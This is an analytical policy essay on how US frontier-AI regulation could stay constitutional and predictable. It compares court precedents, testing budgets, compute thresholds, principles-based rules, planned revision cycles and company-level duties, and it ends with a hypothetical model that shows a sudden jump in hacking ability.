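US courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model is a form of speech or more like selling a product. If it is speech, the Constitution limits the government much more tightly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to get a censor's approval for each film. It held that a state could require advance review only if the censor had to approve the film or go to court within a short fixed period, the censor had to prove in court that the Constitution did not protect the film, and the court had to decide promptly.

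Some judges have applied similar reasoning to software. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), an appeals panel held that the government could not require an export licence for encryption source code under the rules of the time. The court later withdrew the opinion, and the case ended without a new one. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. Model weights are a harder case because no human can read them. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's answers as speech.

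If a model is more like a product, officials can act first and hold a hearing later. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let regulators suspend a bank official charged with a crime, even though the official could wait 90 days for a decision on the suspension.

ARI's emergency plan comes close to meeting the *Freedman* conditions because it requires the government to go to court within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders look defensible under *Mallen* but doubtful under *Freedman*, since a developer could lose its model for 45 days before a judge considered whether the model was dangerous. The Act lets developers argue at any time that the emergency power is unconstitutional. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws with a federal version that might not survive review.

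Third Way's mandatory approval would face the greatest risk in court, because it would stop every covered model until someone approved it. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the review to specific dangerous abilities, since courts are usually more tolerant of rules about what software does than of rules about the ideas it expresses. Courts also distrust licensing laws that let officials refuse for any reason, so published criteria and short deadlines would make a licensing law more likely to survive a challenge and easier to plan for.

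### Who would do the testing?

If CAISI spent its entire $15 million budget reviewing 30 models a year, it would have $500,000 for each. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of processor time on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards alone. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, almost three times what CAISI could spend on an entire review. Sexton considers the current budget too small for systematic testing and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year, or about $3.3 million per model. The June draft of the Great American AI Act called for the same annual amount.

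The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a mandatory test with a deadline is only as strong as the agency's capacity to finish it. Lawmakers have taken some steps towards a stronger agency. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) drafted text to establish a testing centre by law within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. A supporter of the Great American AI Act, quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), mentioned efforts to secure more money for CAISI in the 2027 budget. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that this later bill will produce an "unprepared, underpowered" office with fewer resources than CAISI would have had under the earlier draft.

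Private auditors could add capacity without waiting for Congress to fund it, since developers would pay them. But they would find it harder than a government agency to get classified information about threats, and they would have a reason to please their customers. To counter that incentive, the FRONTIER Act requires auditors to be independent of the industry. An auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

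But the Act would protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, so an auditor that was merely careless would owe nothing. ARI would allow some protection while government examiners were checking the same risks, and reduce it once the public depended mainly on private auditors. Its plan would also send developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one developer.

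The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether the US needs a new auditing industry. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent. ARI would start with government testing and bring in private auditors only for risks where the regulator had certified that there were enough qualified ones. Government examiners would still do a share of the work on every type of risk, so that they could repeat private auditors' tests and catch mistakes.

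## Can rules stay predictable while AI changes every few months?

The proposals in Congress would settle who can stop a dangerous model and for how long. They also have to define which models the rules cover, and that definition may soon become inaccurate because developers keep changing how they build models.

Critics of predictable rules can argue that a rule can't be both precise and lasting when AI changes this quickly. A precise rule has to name a particular quantity or test, and within a year or two new methods can make it a poor measure of danger. A vaguer rule, such as a duty to release only "safe" models, may last longer but gives developers little guidance. Frequent revision doesn't solve the problem, because developers can't plan a model around a requirement that may change before the model is finished.

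If an agency needs 12 months to write a hacking test, and new methods make the test useless nine months after work starts, the test will be out of date three months before it takes effect. Real tests can become outdated this quickly. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer show whether a later model is better at hacking. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards implies that a rule that goes out of date so soon may also never be worth the cost of writing it.

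### Counting computing power

The clearest example is the threshold for training compute, which the state laws set at 10^26 operations and the EU sets at 10^25. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that no research had shown models trained with more than 10^26 operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of California's SB 1047, which used the same number, saw the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

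The threshold works as long as developers make models more capable mainly by training them with more compute. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Such a model does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer, so part of its ability comes from the compute used to run it, which a training threshold doesn't count. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at maths and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Within months, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 at both.

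Developers also need less compute each year to get the same result. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that algorithms improve by about 400% a year. If that means developers need a fifth as much compute each year, an ability that takes just over 10^26 operations today will take about 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after. A new model with that ability would fall below the states' threshold next year and the EU's the year after, but it would be no less dangerous. Meanwhile, compute gets cheaper, so the same threshold covers more and more models no longer near the frontier.

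Training is also becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate artificial training data or on failed training runs. SB 53 settles part of this by counting compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original run. But a model that kept learning while people used it would never have a final compute total. If two states counted compute differently, one might cover a model that the other did not.

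Lawmakers could replace compute with a direct test of dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Requiring developers to run the tests would remove most of that incentive, but the tests would still go out of date.

The critics are largely right about compute thresholds. A developer can still tell months ahead whether a model will cross 10^26 operations, but crossing that line is a less and less reliable sign that the model is dangerous. The threshold still works fairly well for identifying the few companies that can afford the largest training runs.

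### When principles are more certain than rules

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argues that a broad principle need not be less predictable than a precise rule. Braithwaite set out this theory of legal certainty in *Rules and Principles* (2002) and applied it to tax in *Making tax law more certain*. Precise rules make the law certain in simple, stable areas. For complex, changing areas, Braithwaite proposes that the legislature make a broad principle binding and write perhaps a dozen sets of detailed rules for the most common arrangements. These rules serve as worked examples of the principle, which overrides any rule that conflicts with it.

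An AI law of this kind might forbid developers to release a model whose safeguards are too weak for the harm it could do. The law might give the example that a model able to break into more than 20 of 100 test networks needs safeguards that stop 99% of jailbreaks. Suppose a developer builds a model that can break into only 15 of the networks but can take over almost any phone. If the law contained only the network rule, the company could release the model without such safeguards, and the legislature would then add a rule about phones, and later one about cars. Under Braithwaite's scheme, the company would already know from the general ban that the model needs strong safeguards.

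Long lists of precise rules can also make enforcement less consistent. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite studied nursing-home inspections and found that regulators do not necessarily enforce precise rules more reliably than vague standards. They describe a paradox in which making one part of the law more reliable can make the whole less reliable. For example, if there are 500 precise standards and each inspector has time to check only 50, two inspectors who choose at random will have about five standards in common. They could agree on all five and still reach opposite verdicts on the same home.

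The scheme's main weakness is that a developer could follow a worked example exactly and still break the law. Regulators could reduce this risk by treating the example as a defence until they withdraw it, but a company could then exploit its gaps in the meantime. Braithwaite also relies on judges, practitioners and the public coming to share an understanding of the principle. Tax lawyers can develop one from thousands of cases a year, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers and almost no court decisions.

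Principles also need a regulator that companies trust. Black argues in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008) that principles are meant to let firms find new ways to comply, but that firms unsure what enforcers will accept may become quite conservative. Black adds in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010) that if a regulator punishes every minor breach, firms will demand detailed rules and the principles will not last. After the events of June 2026, American AI companies have good reason to demand detailed rules.

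Britain's financial regulator promoted principles-based regulation before the 2008 crisis, though its handbook was still several thousand pages long. After the crisis, critics blamed this approach for lax supervision, and the regulator relaunched it as "outcome based regulation". Detailed rules did not do well in the crisis either, so the episode is weak evidence for returning to them.

There is little other evidence to settle the matter. Pinder argued in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design* that principles would make Australian tax law more certain and less complex, but the government was still phasing in the method. Research for the UK government found few empirical comparisons of the two approaches, and found that most regulators mix them.

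### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues also want regulators of frontier AI to begin with principles, but they expect the regime to become more rule-based over time. Developers would have to follow broad safety principles while regulators and outside parties closely monitored how they did so. The government would urgently build its own expertise. As safety practices matured, regulators could turn the good ones into rules.

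Some duties can become rules much sooner than others. New York could immediately set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents because the deadline doesn't depend on how models work. Rules for protecting a model's weights could follow fairly soon, since they can borrow from ordinary computer security. A rule for deciding whether a model is honest enough to release may be years away. A developer would therefore face firm rules in the settled areas and supervised judgment in the rest.

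The plan is hardest for regulators to carry out when they know least. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. That is plausible, since people can often judge something without being able to write instructions for it, but CAISI would have to do the judging on a budget of $15 million. The researchers also assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. OpenAI probably can, but a start-up with one product may not be able to. Schuett and colleagues accept that a regime with more rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

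*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development in the UK. Anderljung also co-wrote the earlier paper, so this one is not independent support for it. The earlier paper recommends adding rules "over time", but a developer can't tell from that when a principle will become a rule.

### Changing the rules on a known date

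Planned adaptation addresses that problem by setting the dates and procedure for revising a rule in advance. Developers then know when the next version will come, who will write it and what evidence the writers will use, even though they cannot know what it will require.

The US has regulated air pollution this way for decades. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The aim is always to protect public health "with an adequate margin of safety", but the limits change. The EPA first set a yearly limit for fine particles in 1997, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre. It cut the limit to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. A factory owner in 1997 could not have known what the 2024 limit would be, but could have known that the agency would keep reviewing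 it, mainly on the basis of health research.

Such a timetable can also fail. The EPA revised its particle limits in 1987 but did not revise them again until 1997, and only after a health charity had sued it for missing the deadline. In November 2025, under a new president, the agency asked a court to throw out the 2024 limit, arguing that its previous leaders had skipped steps the law required.

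A five-year cycle would be too slow for frontier AI, but a faster one has drawbacks. Suppose a regulator gathers test results up to January 1, publishes a new limit on April 1 after hearing objections, and applies it from July 1. It then starts again with evidence up to July 1. Developers always get three months' notice, but each limit rests on evidence that is six months old when it takes effect and a year old when the next limit replaces it. The regulator could use fresher evidence only by giving developers less notice or less time to object.

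This may still be better than leaving a rule alone for years and then changing it in a panic. In *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, Muchmore (2016) argues that a steady, moderate level of legal uncertainty is likely to be better than large swings between certainty and uncertainty. Muchmore also warns that arguments for legal certainty usually favour somebody. For example, a developer whose models pass the current test would have a strong reason to call for stability just before a review.

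California's SB 53 already includes a mild form of planned adaptation, a yearly review of the law's definitions. The state's technology department can only recommend changes, though, so developers know when its advice will arrive but not whether the legislature will act on it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the main duties to the company instead of trying to define a dangerous model. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, a figure they offer only as an illustration. American law often treats banks and insurers this way because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs hardly change after they leave the factory, so it makes more sense to regulate them one by one.

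Companies change much more slowly than models. A developer that spends $3 billion this year can be fairly sure the law will still cover it in three years, whatever training method it uses by then. Nobody has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, either. The company could report regularly on any major new abilities it finds in its models, and file an immediate report before any decision likely to make them much more capable. The duties could also cover dangers that do not come from one model's abilities, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a thief stealing a secret training method.

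The approach makes it easier to predict who will have duties than what those duties will be. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the duties open, mentioning options from simple disclosure to the constant inspection nuclear plants face. They also concede that the approach could miss dangerous models from smaller developers if powerful abilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer to that. Anthropic found that even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration attack from the Fable 5 dispute, so modest hacking abilities, at least, can reach models well behind the frontier.

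A company might also try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. This seems the smaller problem, since courts have long experience with that tactic and there are few companies to watch.

### Letting private regulators compete

Ball's other proposal would have a government commission license several private regulators, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one or opt out. If it met its regulator's standards and passed yearly audits, nobody could sue it for harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The FRONTIER Act also uses licensed private bodies, but the largest developers could not opt out.

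At present, a judge and jury might decide after an attack what reasonable care would have been. Under Ball's scheme, the developer could read the standard beforehand. A private regulator could also replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature. One that charged too much or demanded pointless paperwork would lose customers.

A regulator might also lose customers by being strict. To discourage developers from picking the most lenient regulator, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would immediately end the protection of all its clients. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. But this also creates a new kind of unpredictability, because a careful company could lose its protection through another company's failure. Ball calls the power a "blunt instrument" that the commission should use only for serious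 misconduct.

The commission might not dare to revoke a regulator's licence at all. If one regulator had certified four of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would immediately expose most of the industry to lawsuits. The developers would know this and could count on keeping their legal protection. That protection would also prevent victims of misuse from recovering their losses from the developer. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit it to smaller harms, such as damage below $500 million.

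### Room for emergencies

Under any of these approaches, a new danger can appear before the rules cover it. Officials need some power to act until the rules are updated, and a predictable regime can grant it within fixed limits on who may act, on what evidence and for how long.

Predictability also depends on how often officials use this power. If developers release 40 frontier models a year and officials stop one by emergency order, each release has a 2.5% chance of being stopped, and a developer can plan around the ordinary rules. If officials stop ten, the chance is 25%, and developers would do better to study how officials decide than to study the rules.

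Expiry dates alone won't keep emergencies rare. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Renewal is easy because the person who holds the power also decides whether to keep it. ARI's plan avoids this by leaving extensions to a court. The court should expect evidence gathered since the order began.

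Lawmakers could also require the regulator to follow each emergency order with a general rule about that danger, perhaps within 90 days. After that, it could no longer use the emergency power against the same danger. If this had applied to the order of June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department would have had until September 10 to publish what kind of jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. Officials might write a poor rule in a hurry, or relabel an old danger as a new one, but other developers would at least learn something from the emergency.

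### A sudden jump in hacking ability

Suppose the company behind the invented model Kestrel spends $3 billion a year on AI research. In March 2028, it tries a new training method on a small model, Kestrel Mini. The model takes only 3 × 10^25 operations to train, yet it breaks into 85 of the 100 test networks. No earlier model of any size has broken into more than 35. The company had planned to release Kestrel Mini in June.

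| Approach | What the company could foresee in March | What it could not foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | The model is too small for the state laws but large enough for the EU's | Whether US officials would improvise a response |
| Binding principle with worked examples | It needs much stronger safeguards, although no example covers a score of 85 | How strong they must be |
| Principles first, rules later | Regulators will examine its reasons for thinking the model is safe | Whether they will accept those reasons |
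| Planned adaptation | The old limit applies in June, and a limit that reflects the jump will start on January 1, 2029 | The new limit |
| Duties on the company | Its spending brings it under the law, so it must report the jump | What officials will do with the report |
| Licensed private regulators | It must meet its regulator's standards to keep its protection from lawsuits | How the regulator will change its test, or whether another client's failure will cost it that protection |
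| Limited emergency power | Who can stop the release, on what evidence and for how long | Whether they will |

With planned adaptation alone, on the six-month cycle described above, the company could release Kestrel Mini in June under a limit that officials had set for much weaker models. The limit due on July 1 would not reflect the jump either, because it would rest on evidence gathered up to January 1. An emergency power would let officials act sooner. Planned adaptation and emergency powers work well together, because the company would know that a limit reflecting the jump was due the following January and that the emergency order would need to last only about six months.

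The results change if a start-up that spends $200 million a year discovers the method. The start-up would not have to report under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law, and its model would still be too small for the state laws to cover. It might not choose a private regulator either. But a binding principle would apply to it, and so would a limit on hacking ability that covered every developer.

No rule could have enabled either company to foresee the jump in January. But a company that ran the network test during training might have seen the score pass 50 some weeks before the model was finished. Under the binding principle or the staged approach, it could then have asked the regulator what safeguards such a model would need and started building them before March.
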